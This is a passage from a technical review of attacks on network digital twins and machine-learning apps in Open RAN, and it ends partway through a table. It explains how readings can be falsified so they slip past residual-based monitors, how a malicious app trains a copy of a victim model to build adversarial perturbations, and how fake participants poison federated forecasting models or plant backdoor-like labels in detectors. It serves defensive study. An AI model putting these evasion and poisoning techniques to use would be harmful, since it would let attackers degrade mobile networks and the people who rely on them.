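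In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later, for example last Tuesday's counts in place of today's. Each value is realistic and follows the usual daily rhythm, but a surge that began this afternoon is missing. An operator can expose a simple replay by making a small change that the attacker does not expect, such as moving a little traffic, and checking whether the counters respond. Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that a stronger attacker can pass this test by adding a false signal to the live readings, which still respond to the change as they should.

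Slow drift starts from the true value and adds an error that grows over days or weeks. At any hour, the error is smaller than normal variation. If the detector also learns from recent data, it gradually accepts the drift as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated a version of this on the Abilene data, with a detector that learned the usual pattern of link traffic and raised an alarm when traffic deviated too far from it. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated denial-of-service attacks. After the attacker had raised traffic on the target flow by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The simulated attacker did this by sending real extra traffic, which the counters reported correctly.

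Scaling multiplies a counter's readings by a constant. A factor of 0.8, for example, turns 10 Gbps into 8 Gbps and preserves the daily traffic pattern. Comparing the readings from the two ends of a link is a good defence if only one end is false. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured a large production network and found that the two ends differed by less than 4% on 95% of links, so a 20% gap would stand out but a 3% gap would not.

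Coordinated falsification is the attack a = Hc. The attacker invents a flow and changes every compromised counter to match it, so comparing those counters with each other doesn't reveal the attack. It requires the most access and knowledge of the four attacks.

### A test on pedestrian counts in Melbourne

The study by Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues uses a twin of pedestrian traffic in Melbourne, not a telecom network. It is still useful here because it tests one monitor, which has a statistical guarantee on its alarms, against all four patterns.

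The data were hourly counts from 58 street counters between 2019 and 2024. The walking network had 9,842 one-way street segments, and the counters covered 1.18% of them. A neural network estimated the flow on every segment and corrected itself as each count arrived. Its alarm score combined the gap between predicted and reported counts with a conservation residual, which measured whether as many people left each junction as entered it. The model allowed for people who appear or disappear at places such as building entrances and transit stops.

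The team scored the hours of a half-year that they assumed was free of attacks, then set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the scores lay above it. This method, conformal calibration, guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% if later hours are statistically interchangeable with the calibration hours. Walking habits shift with the seasons, so the later hours were not interchangeable, and the actual rate was 2.4%. An adaptive version that kept adjusting the threshold lowered the rate to 1.1%, but it does not guarantee the rate for any single hour.

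The team then added simulated attacks to the data for 2023 and 2024. The table shows results with five compromised counters. "Best rival" is CATCH, the strongest published detector in the comparison, with its threshold set for the same false-alarm rate.

| Pattern | Median delay, twin with conservation | Median delay, best rival | Attacks the twin missed for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 15 hours | 17 hours | 3% |
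| Scaling by 0.8 | 13 hours | 14 hours | 2% |
| Drift over 30 days | 79 hours | 86 hours | 26% |
| Coordinated | 31 hours | 93 hours | Not given |

The conservation residual made little difference to detecting the simpler patterns but a large difference to detecting coordinated falsification. Without it, the same twin took 95 hours to detect coordinated falsification. A method based on the work of Fawzi and colleagues took 141 hours, since its guarantee requires enough sensors to determine the state and Melbourne has far too few. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe the 30-day drift as effectively invisible within a week. Their own figures are somewhat better than that description suggests, since the twin caught about three quarters of those attacks, but a median delay of more than three days would be far too long for a controller that acts every few minutes.

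The team also measured how much damage an attacker with full knowledge of the twin could do while staying below the alarm threshold. With one counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's estimated pedestrian traffic if the twin did not account for conservation and 4.3% if it did, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the attacker could misplace 62.8% without conservation, and accounting for it reduced that figure by only 19%. These results probably overstate the protection, because the team used one attack algorithm and a better one might find more damaging attacks.

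The street map was essential. When the team replaced it with a graph that linked nearby places regardless of the streets between them, the reduction with five counters fell from 39% to 9%. A network twin would presumably depend on its map in the same way, so an insider who edited the map could weaken this defence too.

A guarantee of this kind limits false alarms but not missed attacks. A false-alarm rate of 1.1% means about one false alarm every four days with hourly checks, but about three a day at network speed, with checks every five minutes. When pedestrian numbers collapsed during the pandemic, with no attacker involved, the adaptive monitor flagged 42% of the hours in the first month, settling down after 19 days. Adapting this way is useful after a lockdown, but the method adjusts to any long run of alarms, whatever the cause, so it would presumably also come to treat a sustained attack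 as normal if nobody investigated.

A backbone operator has counters at both ends of its links, which gives it much better coverage than Melbourne. It should be able to catch more false data, but the study gives no way to estimate how much more.

### Where the theory stops

The proof that the residual stays the same depends on the model being linear. In the longer journal version of *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids and that the attack may then have less effect. In a network, traffic stops adding up linearly once a link is full. Suppose the attacker on the four-counter path had simply subtracted 8 from every reading. After the controller's change, the link would carry its maximum of 12 and the counters would report 4, while the controller expected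 10. This mismatch would expose the attack just as it began to do harm. A more careful attacker would report 10. For twins that predict delay with neural networks, no comparably simple formula describes which false inputs will pass, though readings that match some other normal state would still be undetectable.

Route changes make both the attacker's and the defender's jobs harder. H depends on the routes, which a controller may rewrite every few minutes, so an attacker with yesterday's routes could falsify the wrong counters and set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues make the same point about power grids, where maintenance and breakdowns keep altering the configuration. But the operator also has to tolerate larger residuals, because the counters are read at slightly different moments and routes do not all switch at once. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use that tolerance to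 inject errors even when a perfectly hidden attack is impossible.

The theorems also assume an exceptionally capable attacker. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the attacker complete knowledge of the system and its current state, and unlimited computing power. A proof under those assumptions can show that an undetectable attack exists, but not how likely a real intruder is to find it. Partial knowledge may be enough for a small target. To falsify the path from A to C, an attacker needs to know only which four counters lie on it. Access may also be easier than in a power grid, where many meters sit in protected substations. A router reports all its counters through its own software, so one intrusion could falsify them all.

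## Testbed experiments on machine-learning apps in radio networks

Many apps that manage radio networks use neural networks. No simple formula shows which false inputs will mislead a neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They build or emulate a small radio network, feed false data to the apps and measure the effect on service. Most of this work concerns evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a trained model's inputs, but not the model itself, to cause wrong decisions.

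*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete of these experiments. The team, from two universities and the test-equipment maker Keysight, attacked one xApp and one rApp and checked in both cases whether phones received worse service.

### How one app learns to mislead another

The attacker in this study is a malicious app on the same RIC as its victim. It can read the victim's input measurements and decisions, and it can alter the measurements before the victim uses them. It cannot inspect the victim's model or training data. In slides for a later talk, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2026) add that the attacker also cannot query the victim, so it has to learn from the decisions the victim makes in normal operation.

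An app could reach this position through a tampered product from a supplier, a default password, or a role that lets it write to data it only needs to read. Signatures and access roles should prevent some of this if the operator sets them up correctly.

In the main experiment, the app first recorded 3,000 of the victim's inputs and the resulting decisions. It then used them to train several neural networks to imitate the victim. The plan is to keep the network that agrees with the victim most often on examples outside its training data. This copy may have a very different internal design, but it has learned to separate the same cases, so an input that fools the copy often fools the victim too.

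Because the attacker owns the copy, it can calculate how changing each number in an input affects the output. One victim model takes spectrograms as input, which are images of a radio signal's strength across time and frequency. Each contains about 49,000 numbers. Changing each number slightly in the harmful direction can flip the model's decision because the small effects add up.

The disturbance budget limits how large the nudge may be. If x is the true input and δ the change, the victim sees

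x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the budget. For the spectrograms, the reported results imply that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the budget applies to each pixel. A budget of 0.05 therefore lets the attacker change any pixel by up to a twentieth of its full range, and a budget of 0.5 by up to half.

### Why the attacker prepares the disturbance in advance

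An attacker could calculate a new disturbance for every input. That makes the best use of the budget, but it takes time, and an xApp acts within a second. On the team's hardware, the simplest method needed 4 seconds per spectrogram with a copy based on DenseNet, a deep image-recognition network, and 1.4 seconds with MobileNet, a lighter one. The attacker would miss 87.5% of spectrograms with DenseNet and 64.5% with MobileNet. Those percentages fit a network that produces a spectrogram every half second, where eight would arrive during DenseNet's 4-second calculation and the attacker would alter only one.

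Gajjar and colleagues avoid the delay with a universal disturbance, a fixed pattern u that misleads the model on most inputs:

f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for most x, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) is the model's decision on x. The attacker works through the recorded inputs, adjusts u whenever it fails to change the copy's answer, and trims u to stay within the budget. All the slow work happens before the attack. After that, the malicious app only has to add the same numbers to each new input.

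The fixed pattern does less damage for the same budget. With a DenseNet copy and a budget of 0.2, disturbances calculated for each input cut the victim's accuracy to 66%, while the fixed pattern cut it only to 89%. An attacker on a fast control loop would probably still accept the fixed pattern, because a stronger disturbance has no effect if it arrives late.

The delay depends on the size of the copy as well as the method. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on a similar testbed, in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the victim's small model. Disturbances calculated for each input reduced throughput. A one-step calculation did slightly more harm than a more thorough five-step one, which the study attributes to the extra time the five steps took. An attacker with a small enough copy or faster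 hardware might not need a fixed pattern.

### An interference detector that misses a jammer

Gajjar and colleagues tested the xApp attack over the air, with one phone, one base station and a jammer, all built from software-controlled radios. The RIC ran on a separate server. The xApp classified spectrograms of the phone's signal as clean or jammed. When it reported jamming, the base station adjusted the data coding to suit the conditions, which kept errors low. Otherwise, the base station used a fixed setting.

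The table shows how often the xApp was right under the fixed pattern. Half of the spectrograms contained jamming. "Agreement" is the share of cases in which the copy and the victim gave the same answer before the attack.

| Design of the copy | Agreement | Victim's accuracy, budget 0.05 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 98.9% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 37.3% |
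| MobileNet | 82.8% | 99.3% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 99.3% | 93.3% | 76.4% |

At the smallest budget, the fixed patterns from copies with a different design had almost no effect. Even at a budget of 0.2, the xApp was right about nine times out of ten. The attack needed a large budget to work well.

How often a copy agreed with the victim model was also a poor predictor of how well the attack worked. ResNet, another image-recognition network, matched the victim's answers 98.8% of the time but produced the weakest attack in the table, weaker than that of a single-layer network that matched only 62.3%. An attacker can measure agreement in advance but not success, and so might well choose a copy that produces a barely effective attack.

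Because half of the samples were jammed, an xApp that always reported "clean" would have an overall accuracy of 50% even though it never detected jamming. The 59.8% with MobileNet could therefore mean that the xApp missed most of the jamming, or that it missed some jamming and also reported jamming in clean samples.

The team used MobileNet for the test on the live radio link. The xApp failed to detect the interference, so the base station kept its fixed setting, errors rose and throughput fell. Disturbances calculated for each input had a less consistent effect because they sometimes arrived too late. The team plotted the loss of throughput but did not report a number for it.

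This test may understate how effective the attack could be. Gajjar and colleagues rejected DenseNet for being too slow, but its slowness matters only when the attacker calculates a disturbance for each input. A fixed pattern from DenseNet would have been more effective than one from MobileNet and just as quick to apply. However, the attacker needed a jammer as well as a malicious app. Misleading this xApp on a clean channel does much less harm because there is no interference for it to miss.

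### A power-saving app that switches off busy cells

The rApp in the study saves electricity by switching cells on and off. Each sector has one coverage cell, which reaches about 2 kilometres, and two capacity cells, which add speed within about 300 metres. The rApp reads the share of radio resources in use at these cells and their neighbours. It then chooses one of six actions: switching on either capacity cell or both, or switching off either or both.

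The rApp chooses among six actions, so an attacker may want it to make a particular mistake. Gajjar and colleagues built a version of the fixed pattern that pushes inputs towards one chosen action. An attack counts as a targeted success if the rApp picks that action, and as an untargeted success if it picks any wrong one. The team trained and tested the models on 40 days of load data from a real city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes. The table gives the success rates for the two strongest copies at the largest budget.

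| Budget | MobileNet, targeted | MobileNet, untargeted | ResNet, targeted | ResNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 14.6% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 16.1% |
| 0.2 | 11.4% | 34.6% | 37.6% | 58.5% |
| 0.3 | 20.9% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 90.0% | 59.1% | 89.6% |

The best result, 68.8% targeted and 90.0% untargeted, came from the MobileNet copy, but the study's own rule for choosing a copy would have picked ResNet, which agreed with the victim slightly more often (99.75% against 99.59%). A larger budget did not always help. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that the disturbed values sometimes hit the limits of the valid range, which cut off part of the pattern.

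The untargeted figure also overstates the danger to customers, because some wrong actions don't harm them. If the rApp keeps two cells with little traffic running all night, the operator wastes electricity but customers' connections don't slow down.

The team measured the effect on service with Keysight's emulator, which imitates base stations and phones in software. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. Ten phones used each coverage cell, and between 0 and 55 used the capacity cells. At peak time, the attack switched off two capacity cells. Their users moved to the coverage cell beneath them, which became overloaded, and download throughput dropped sharply. The study again plots the drop as a curve.

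An attacker has much more time when targeting an rApp. A more thorough method, using a DenseNet copy, took just under 30 minutes to calculate individual disturbances for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker could alter around 250 inputs in the 15 minutes between load reports, and would need the fixed pattern only to reach more cells than that.

### How visible the changes would be

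Anyone looking at the altered spectrograms would probably notice something wrong. In the 2024 experiment, a budget of 0.03 already produced visible differences, and the attacks that Gajjar and colleagues found most effective used a budget of 0.5, more than 16 times larger. A fixed pattern does not use the whole budget on every pixel, but at 0.5 the patterns from DenseNet and MobileNet still changed the image by about 0.16 on average, roughly a sixth of the full range. Gajjar and colleagues leave a proper study of visibility to future work.

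Nobody inspects a new spectrogram every half second, so software would have to detect the attack. The range check that ETSI's specification requires would miss it, because the attacker keeps every value within the valid range. A check designed for this attack should detect it much more easily. The same pattern repeats in every input, so it should show up when software compares the average of many inputs with an older average.

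For the power-saving rApp, if load runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 would let the attacker report a cell at 80% load as being at 30%. An operator could compare that figure with the number of connected phones or the volume of traffic the cell delivered, so the attacker would have to falsify those as well. The theory of traffic counters describes this kind of coordinated falsification.

Such cross-checks are uncommon in defences for radio apps. According to *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (2025), most earlier work on protecting these apps retrains the models or tests them offline, and does not check whether live telemetry makes sense.

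### Adversarial training and defensive distillation

Gajjar and colleagues tested two defences that change the model and add no delay when it runs. For adversarial training, they made seven perturbed versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms, with perturbation budgets from 0.02 to 0.5, and added them to the training data with the correct labels.

Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's output probabilities, such as "80% jammed, 20% clean", instead of on a single label for each input. This should make the second model's output change more gradually as the input changes, which gives an attacker less information about how to alter the input to do the most harm.

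Both defences forced the attacker to make larger changes to defeat the interference detector, but neither stopped the attack. A detector counted as defeated once its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. The average change needed was about 0.05 larger with distillation than with no defence, and about 0.16 larger with adversarial training. An average change of 0.35 defeated the detector under either defence. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was again the better defence overall, though distillation did better against small changes.

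In their slides, Gajjar and colleagues call this "only partial protection". That is fair, but an attack with an average change of 0.35 alters pixels by an average of about a third of their range. A change that large should be hard to hide from even a crude data check, so adversarial training could still be useful alongside one.

The experiment also made adversarial training look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice, because the team generated the misleading training examples with DenseNet, the same design that the attacker used for its copy. A real operator would not know the attacker's design. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that a model can also fit known attacks so closely that it becomes weaker against new ones, and that adversarial training may require more computation than equipment in a radio network can provide.

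In the 2024 experiment, distillation worked better than adversarial training, the reverse of what Gajjar and colleagues found. Distillation restored the detector to roughly its normal accuracy at every budget tested, up to 0.1, while adversarial training helped little with spectrograms. Two differences in design could explain this. The 2024 team trained against disturbances of one size, 0.02, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes. The 2024 attack also depended on the victim's own gradients (the calculation of which direction does most harm), which distillation is meant to obscure. An attacker who trains a copy of the model can use the copy's gradients instead. Gajjar and colleagues give this explanation for distillation's weak results in their tests, but they did not test it separately.

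Results against one kind of attacker are a weak basis for choosing a defence. An operator who had read only the 2024 results might reasonably have chosen distillation and then found it gave little protection against an attacker with a copy of the model.

### False reports from base stations

A malicious app alters data after it reaches the RIC, but a compromised base station can send false data from the start. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) studies this second case. KPIs, or key performance indicators, are measurements such as throughput and the share of radio resources in use. The attacker either controls a base station or intercepts its reports on the way to the RIC, which is itself trustworthy. Despite the name, the attack is closer to evasion than to data poisoning because it does not change the training data.

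The team ran a commercial emulator for three hours with 50 phones and three base stations, recording six measurements per phone every second. Half of the phones used ordinary broadband and half used a service designed for high reliability and short delays. The team replaced the true values with artificial ones for some phones at random times. To create these, it modelled each phone's usual range of values statistically, then multiplied the average and the spread by 1.2 to 1.5.

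A neural network then classified the reports as true or false and caught between 62% and 99% of the false ones. It did best with strongly inflated values and long sequences of reports, and worst with values inflated by a factor of 1.2 and short sequences. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most decisions on the near-real-time RIC but not for the fastest, at 10 milliseconds. The detector marks suspicious reports, and each xApp decides whether to use them.

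The 99% figure probably overstates how well the detector would work against a real attacker. Values generated from a statistical model may not change from second to second as real traffic does, and a neural network trained on sequences could learn to detect the difference. An attacker who multiplied the genuine readings by 1.2 would preserve their pattern over time. The detector was also trained on the same kind of falsification it was tested on, an advantage it would not have against an attacker who used a different method.

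Longer sequences also delay detection. With one report per second, the xApp has several seconds to act on false reports if the detector needs many of them to identify them reliably.

Alimohammadi and colleagues rated the likely harm to the network for six uses of the RIC, but did not measure any. They put traffic steering (moving phones between cells) and energy saving in the highest category, because errors there could disconnect phones or leave areas without coverage. For energy saving, though, the dangerous false report is one that makes a busy cell look quiet, and the emulation tested only inflated values. How well the detector would catch understated load is therefore unknown.

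A base station might also send false reports without an intruder. When several operators share a radio network, one may gain from attracting phones to its own cells. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on a testbed that joins a simulated radio network to the O-RAN Software Community's RIC. One cell falsified its reported performance, which distorted the traffic steering. An honest operator's cells would then lose users they could have served. Identity checks are little help because the cell is a legitimate member of the network.

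*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey from November, describes how attackers can also use large numbers of compromised phones to falsify the measurements that both RICs use. It still treats false measurements and evasion as open problems for Open RAN.

### A false link that swallows all traffic

An attacker can mislead a radio controller without altering any measurements. Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues describe one such attack, Bearer Migration Poisoning, in *Poisoning Bearer Context Migration in O-RAN 5G Network*. It tricks the controller into moving a bearer, the path that carries a user's data through the network, to a path that does not exist.

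The attack exploits the way many software-defined networks map their layout. The controller sends a probe to a device, which forwards it through all its ports. The device at the far end of each link returns the probe to the controller. If a probe sent to one device comes back from another, the controller records a link between them.

Suppose the attacker has taken over two computers, one attached to a base station's distributed unit and one attached to a distant unit that forwards users' data. The first computer receives a probe and sends it to the second over a private channel. The second passes it to the distant unit, which returns it to the controller. The controller's map now shows a direct link between the two units, although none exists. A routing xApp looking for the shortest path chooses the false link, and the controller moves users' traffic onto it.

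Authenticating the probe does not help, because the controller sent it and nobody has changed it. The attacker corrupts the network map without access to the data store that holds it.

In the experiment, two phones had been receiving about 10 Mbps (megabits per second) and sending about 8. After the attack began, both figures fell to zero, and the share of lost packets rose to 20% and then 100%. No other experiment discussed here produced such a complete loss of service. Soltani and colleagues expect monitoring software to raise an alert, but think engineers would need to investigate further to find the cause.

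The team also calculated how many extra control messages the attack creates. By its formula, one false link raises the count from 2 messages to 17, which the team describes as about a tenfold increase, and ten false links raise it to 107. The team converted these counts into delays by assuming that every bit takes a millisecond to send. Real links are far faster, so only the ratios between the delays are informative.

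*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* lists this attack among those on the near-real-time RIC, but the experiment did not use a RIC. Soltani and colleagues ran it on Mininet, which emulates ordinary wired networks, with the general-purpose controller Floodlight, because the radio software available to them could not yet run the relevant units separately. They assumed that a RIC would discover links in the same way. The wrong choice came from a plain shortest-path calculation, not a machine-learning model, so replacing a neural network with a simpler algorithm doesn't protect a controller that has a false map of the network.

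### The access each attack assumes

| Study | What the attacker controls | Where the experiment ran | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar and colleagues, xApp | An app that can read and write shared data, plus a jammer | One phone and one base station, over the air | Lower throughput, more errors |
| Gajjar and colleagues, rApp | An app that can read and write load data | Nine emulated cells | Lower throughput at peak |
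| Alimohammadi and colleagues | A base station, or its connection to the RIC | 50 emulated phones, three base stations | Not measured |
| Soltani and colleagues | Two computers attached to network units, and a channel between them | An emulated wired network with two phones | Complete loss |

Researchers disagree about which position is easiest for an attacker to reach. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) argues that a malicious xApp requires little money compared with a fake base station or a jammer. Soltani and colleagues call their attacker weak because it needs no control over the RIC, the radio equipment or any app. Both claims are plausible, but they concern different kinds of difficulty. An app is cheap to write, but getting it admitted with the right permissions may be difficult. Compromising two computers beside the right units may be easier, but only if the operator's network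 has such computers.

A malicious app needs write permission to carry out this attack. An app that can only read the shared data can still train a copy of its victim, but it cannot insert the disturbance. An operator who audits write permissions could therefore stop this version of the attack without improving any model. Read access still has some value to an attacker. Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an outsider subscribed to a RIC's analytics and used them to time a jammer. The jammer did about as much harm as one that transmits constantly, but used much less energy.

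Signing each measurement when it is first stored would reveal later changes by a malicious app, but it would not reveal that a base station had reported false figures or that a probe had been relayed.

### From nine cells to a region

None of these experiments caused, or tried to cause, a regional outage. The largest network in which anyone measured harm had nine cells, while operators may run tens of thousands of sites. Gajjar and colleagues point out that the possible scale of an attack depends on how many cells one model manages. Their success rates come from a whole city's load data, so the fixed pattern worked on more than one or two unusual cells, but they measured lost throughput only in the small emulated network.

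The rApp's design also limits the damage. All six of its actions concern capacity cells, so an attacker who controlled every decision still could not use it to switch off a coverage cell. An attack across a city at peak time would probably slow connections and cause many to fail in crowded places, but most phones would keep a signal. An rApp with permission to switch off coverage cells would be far more dangerous, and an operator can withhold that permission when it installs the app.

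The testbeds lacked many protections that an operator could have in place. The over-the-air network used a simplified version of the connection between the RIC and the base station, and nothing checked live data for tampering. A similar limit applies to *Security evaluation of 6G-oriented and O-RAN networks through targeted attacks* (2026), in which an attacker impersonated part of a base station on a virtual testbed, disrupted service and read users' traffic. According to the study, the results apply to the unprotected connection it tested and not to networks that enforce the relevant protections.

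Operators don't always enforce them, so the results are a fair warning about badly configured networks. But every attack tested starts with an intruder who already has the necessary access, and the experiments don't estimate how often a real intruder would gain it.

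## Simulation experiments on poisoned network twins

In most of the radio-app experiments, the attacker falsified the model's input data without changing the model itself. An attacker can also corrupt a model during training. A twin that many base stations train together is an obvious target because each station contributes to a model that all of them use. Researchers have tested such attacks in simulation, using recorded traffic and no radio equipment.

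### How base stations train one twin together

A forecasting model contains many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's forecasts fit past traffic. Federated learning trains a model without collecting every base station's traffic records on one server. Each station trains a local twin on its own traffic and sends only the parameters to the server. The server merges them into a global twin and sends it back, and the stations continue training from there.

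Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe a two-stage version. The stations first build the global twin from historical traffic, all reporting at the same time. They then update it with live data, each reporting when it is ready.

The simplest way to merge the local twins is to average them. If θᵢ is the list of parameters from station i and there are n stations, the new global twin is

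θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

with each parameter averaged separately.

Suppose ten stations report one parameter. Nine correctly send 1, and the tenth sends a false value of −9. The average is (9 − 9)/10 = 0, so the false update cancels the other nine, and a more extreme value would move the average further. The median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, is still 1. It stays at 1 as long as fewer than half of the updates are false, however extreme they are.

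### Fake twins in a simulation of Milan

Model poisoning means sending corrupted parameters into a model that many participants train jointly. Earlier poisoning attacks on traffic forecasts required the attacker to control real base stations. Zhang and colleagues consider such control unrealistic, so they instead add fake base stations to the training, each with its own fake twin.

A fake twin has its own untrained initial model and the current global twin, which the server sends to everyone. By comparing the two, it can tell which way training has moved the parameters and push them back. It can do this without traffic data and without knowing the other stations' parameters or the server's merging rule. If a parameter started at 0 and honest training has raised it to 1, a fake twin that pushes back ten times as far sends 1 − 10 = −9. This is the false update in the example above, which returns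 the average to its untrained value.

MPAF, an older attack with fake participants, exaggerated its updates by a factor of up to a million, which a server could easily spot. Zhang and colleagues start from a factor of 10 and argue that the server can't tell the result from an honest update. That depends on how much honest stations differ, since a value of −9 would stand out among nine values of 1.

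The traffic data came from Telecom Italia and covered Milan, divided into 10,000 squares about 235 metres across. The simulation treated each square as the area of one base station. The team picked 100 stations at random, set the share of fake twins at 20% and forecast internet traffic. It measured the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between forecast and actual traffic, and recorded any error above 100 as 100.

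The table shows the errors from the first stage of training. The fourth column shows how many of five earlier attacks raised the error to that ceiling.

| Merging rule | How it combines the updates | Error without attack | Earlier attacks that reached 100, of five | Error with fake twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages them all | 0.281 | 4 | 100 or more |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 0.281 | 0 | 100 or more |
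| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0.281 | 0 | 100 or more |
| Krum | Picks the one update closest to the others | 0.291 | 2 | 100 or more |
| FoolsGold | Weights stations by how similar their updates are | 0.283 | 4 | 100 or more |
| FABA | Drops the updates furthest from the average | 0.289 | 2 | 100 or more |
| FLTrust | Weights updates by similarity to the server's own model | 0.312 | 2 | 100 or more |
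| FLAIR | Weights stations by changes of direction and past behaviour | 0.286 | 3 | 100 or more |
| GLID | Trims outliers, then takes a weighted average | 0.281 | 0 | 72.5 |

According to these figures, the fake twins ruined the forecasts under every rule, including the three that had withstood all five earlier attacks. Under the median rule, the error rose with the share of fake twins, from 0.284 at 5% to 0.313 at 10% and at least 100 at 20%.

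The Zheng attack, which controls genuine stations, was the only earlier attack that never reached the ceiling. It raised the error under plain averaging to 0.768, about 2.7 times normal. Zhang and colleagues question how effective it is, but an operator might worry about it more than the others. A merely poor forecast could stay in service for weeks, whereas someone should notice a forecast that is wrong by a factor of hundreds and stop using it the same day.

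### A defence that trims outlying parameters

The last rule in the table, global-local inconsistency detection (GLID), is the team's own defence. For each parameter, the server calculates the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the updates. It marks the points three standard deviations above and below the mean and converts them into percentiles, which give the share of updates below each point. Any value outside that range gets zero weight. The server then takes a weighted average of the rest, with weights

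wᵢ = σ / |θᵢ − m|

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation, so values near the mean count for more. An ordinary trimmed mean discards the same share of updates every time, including honest ones from stations with unusual traffic. GLID discards only what falls outside the range.

GLID kept the error at 0.281 or 0.282 against all five earlier attacks, but the error rose to 72.453 with the fake twins. Zhang and colleagues present this as resilience because the other rules reached 100, but it is still about 258 times the normal error, too high for any operator to use the forecast. With three other ways of estimating the range, the error reached 100. With fixed percentile ranges, it was never lower than about 75, even when the server kept only the middle 40% of values.

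Arithmetic suggests one reason why GLID struggles. In another example with ten updates, eight have a value of 1 and two are fakes with a value of −9. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 4, so the fakes are two standard deviations from the mean, well within the limit of three. GLID therefore keeps them, with less weight, and arrives at 0.41, while the median is still 1. More extreme fakes would not be easier to catch, because they would increase the standard deviation as well as their distance from the mean. At most a ninth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from its mean, so GLID's default setting can't remove all the fakes if they make up 20% of the updates.

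The team did not test an attacker who knew about GLID, so the fake twins were not adapted to its merging rule. This is a serious gap because an informed attacker could calculate the defence's limits. Like the residual checks on traffic counters, GLID compares values with each other and has trouble with false values that agree among themselves.

### Figures that do not fit together

The published numbers have problems beyond the choice of attacker. For GLID with the fake twins, Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 72.453 and a mean squared error of 27.548. A mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error for the same forecasts. The square of 72.453 is about 5,250, so the two figures can't both describe the same forecasts on the same scale.

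An earlier conference version, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), reported 36 mean absolute errors below the ceiling for the same rules and attacks. Each is exactly 0.070 higher in the journal version, with the smallest rising from 0.211 to 0.281 and the largest from 72.383 to 72.453. New training runs would normally change the errors by different amounts.

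The collapse of the median is also surprising. With 20% fakes, the median of each parameter always stays within the range of honest values in any single round. Small shifts could build up over many rounds, because honest stations restart from a slightly worse model each time. But MPAF should then have caused a similar buildup, since it pushes in much the same direction and the median depends only on which side a false value lies, not on how far away it is. MPAF left the median's error unchanged at 0.281. GLID's scores against the earlier attacks are surprisingly good. Those attacks scaled their updates by 1,000 and came from 20% of the stations, so some of them should have stayed within GLID's range and done damage.

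A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Digital Network Twins for Next-Generation Wireless* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), renamed the attack and the defence but reported the same figures, including 72.453 and 27.548. Until another group repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that the median fails against a minority of fakes. The example with ten updates is enough to show the weakness of plain averaging. In September 2026, *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) still recommended median and trimmed-mean merging to limit the effect of corrupted updates, along with filtering out participants that have a poor reputation. That advice seems reasonable.

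Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can build a fake base station cheaply with open-source tools. That is probably true, but getting the operator's server to accept the station's updates is harder. An operator knows which base stations it owns and can require each one to prove its identity with a certificate, as Open RAN already does for apps. It should notice twenty unknown stations in a group of about a hundred when it checks its inventory. The threat is more plausible where several companies share a network or train a model together, or where a supplier's faulty software runs on many genuine stations.

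Operators could also use a simple test that the study did not try. The attack corrupts the model but not the traffic measurements, so each station could run the new global twin on its own traffic from the previous day and keep the old twin if the forecasts got much worse. A twin with an error of 72 or 100 would fail this test immediately.

### Teaching a detector to ignore an attack

A twin can also be used to detect intrusions, and poisoned training data can cause it to miss some of them. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Anomaly Detectors in Digital Twin-Based Networks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a design in which each device's twin holds a summary of the device's traffic, with details such as the protocol, the duration of each flow and the number of packets. A detector uses these summaries to classify each flow as benign or as a particular type of attack.

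Li and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a public dataset of labelled traffic flows that includes 14 types of attack. They took one attack flow from the test data, changed its label to "benign" and added it to the training data repeatedly until the detector had memorised it. The attacker must be able to add labelled examples to the training data but does not need to see the model. Li and colleagues think a malicious twin could do this by sharing poisoned samples with other twins over time.

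| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence that the planted flow is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
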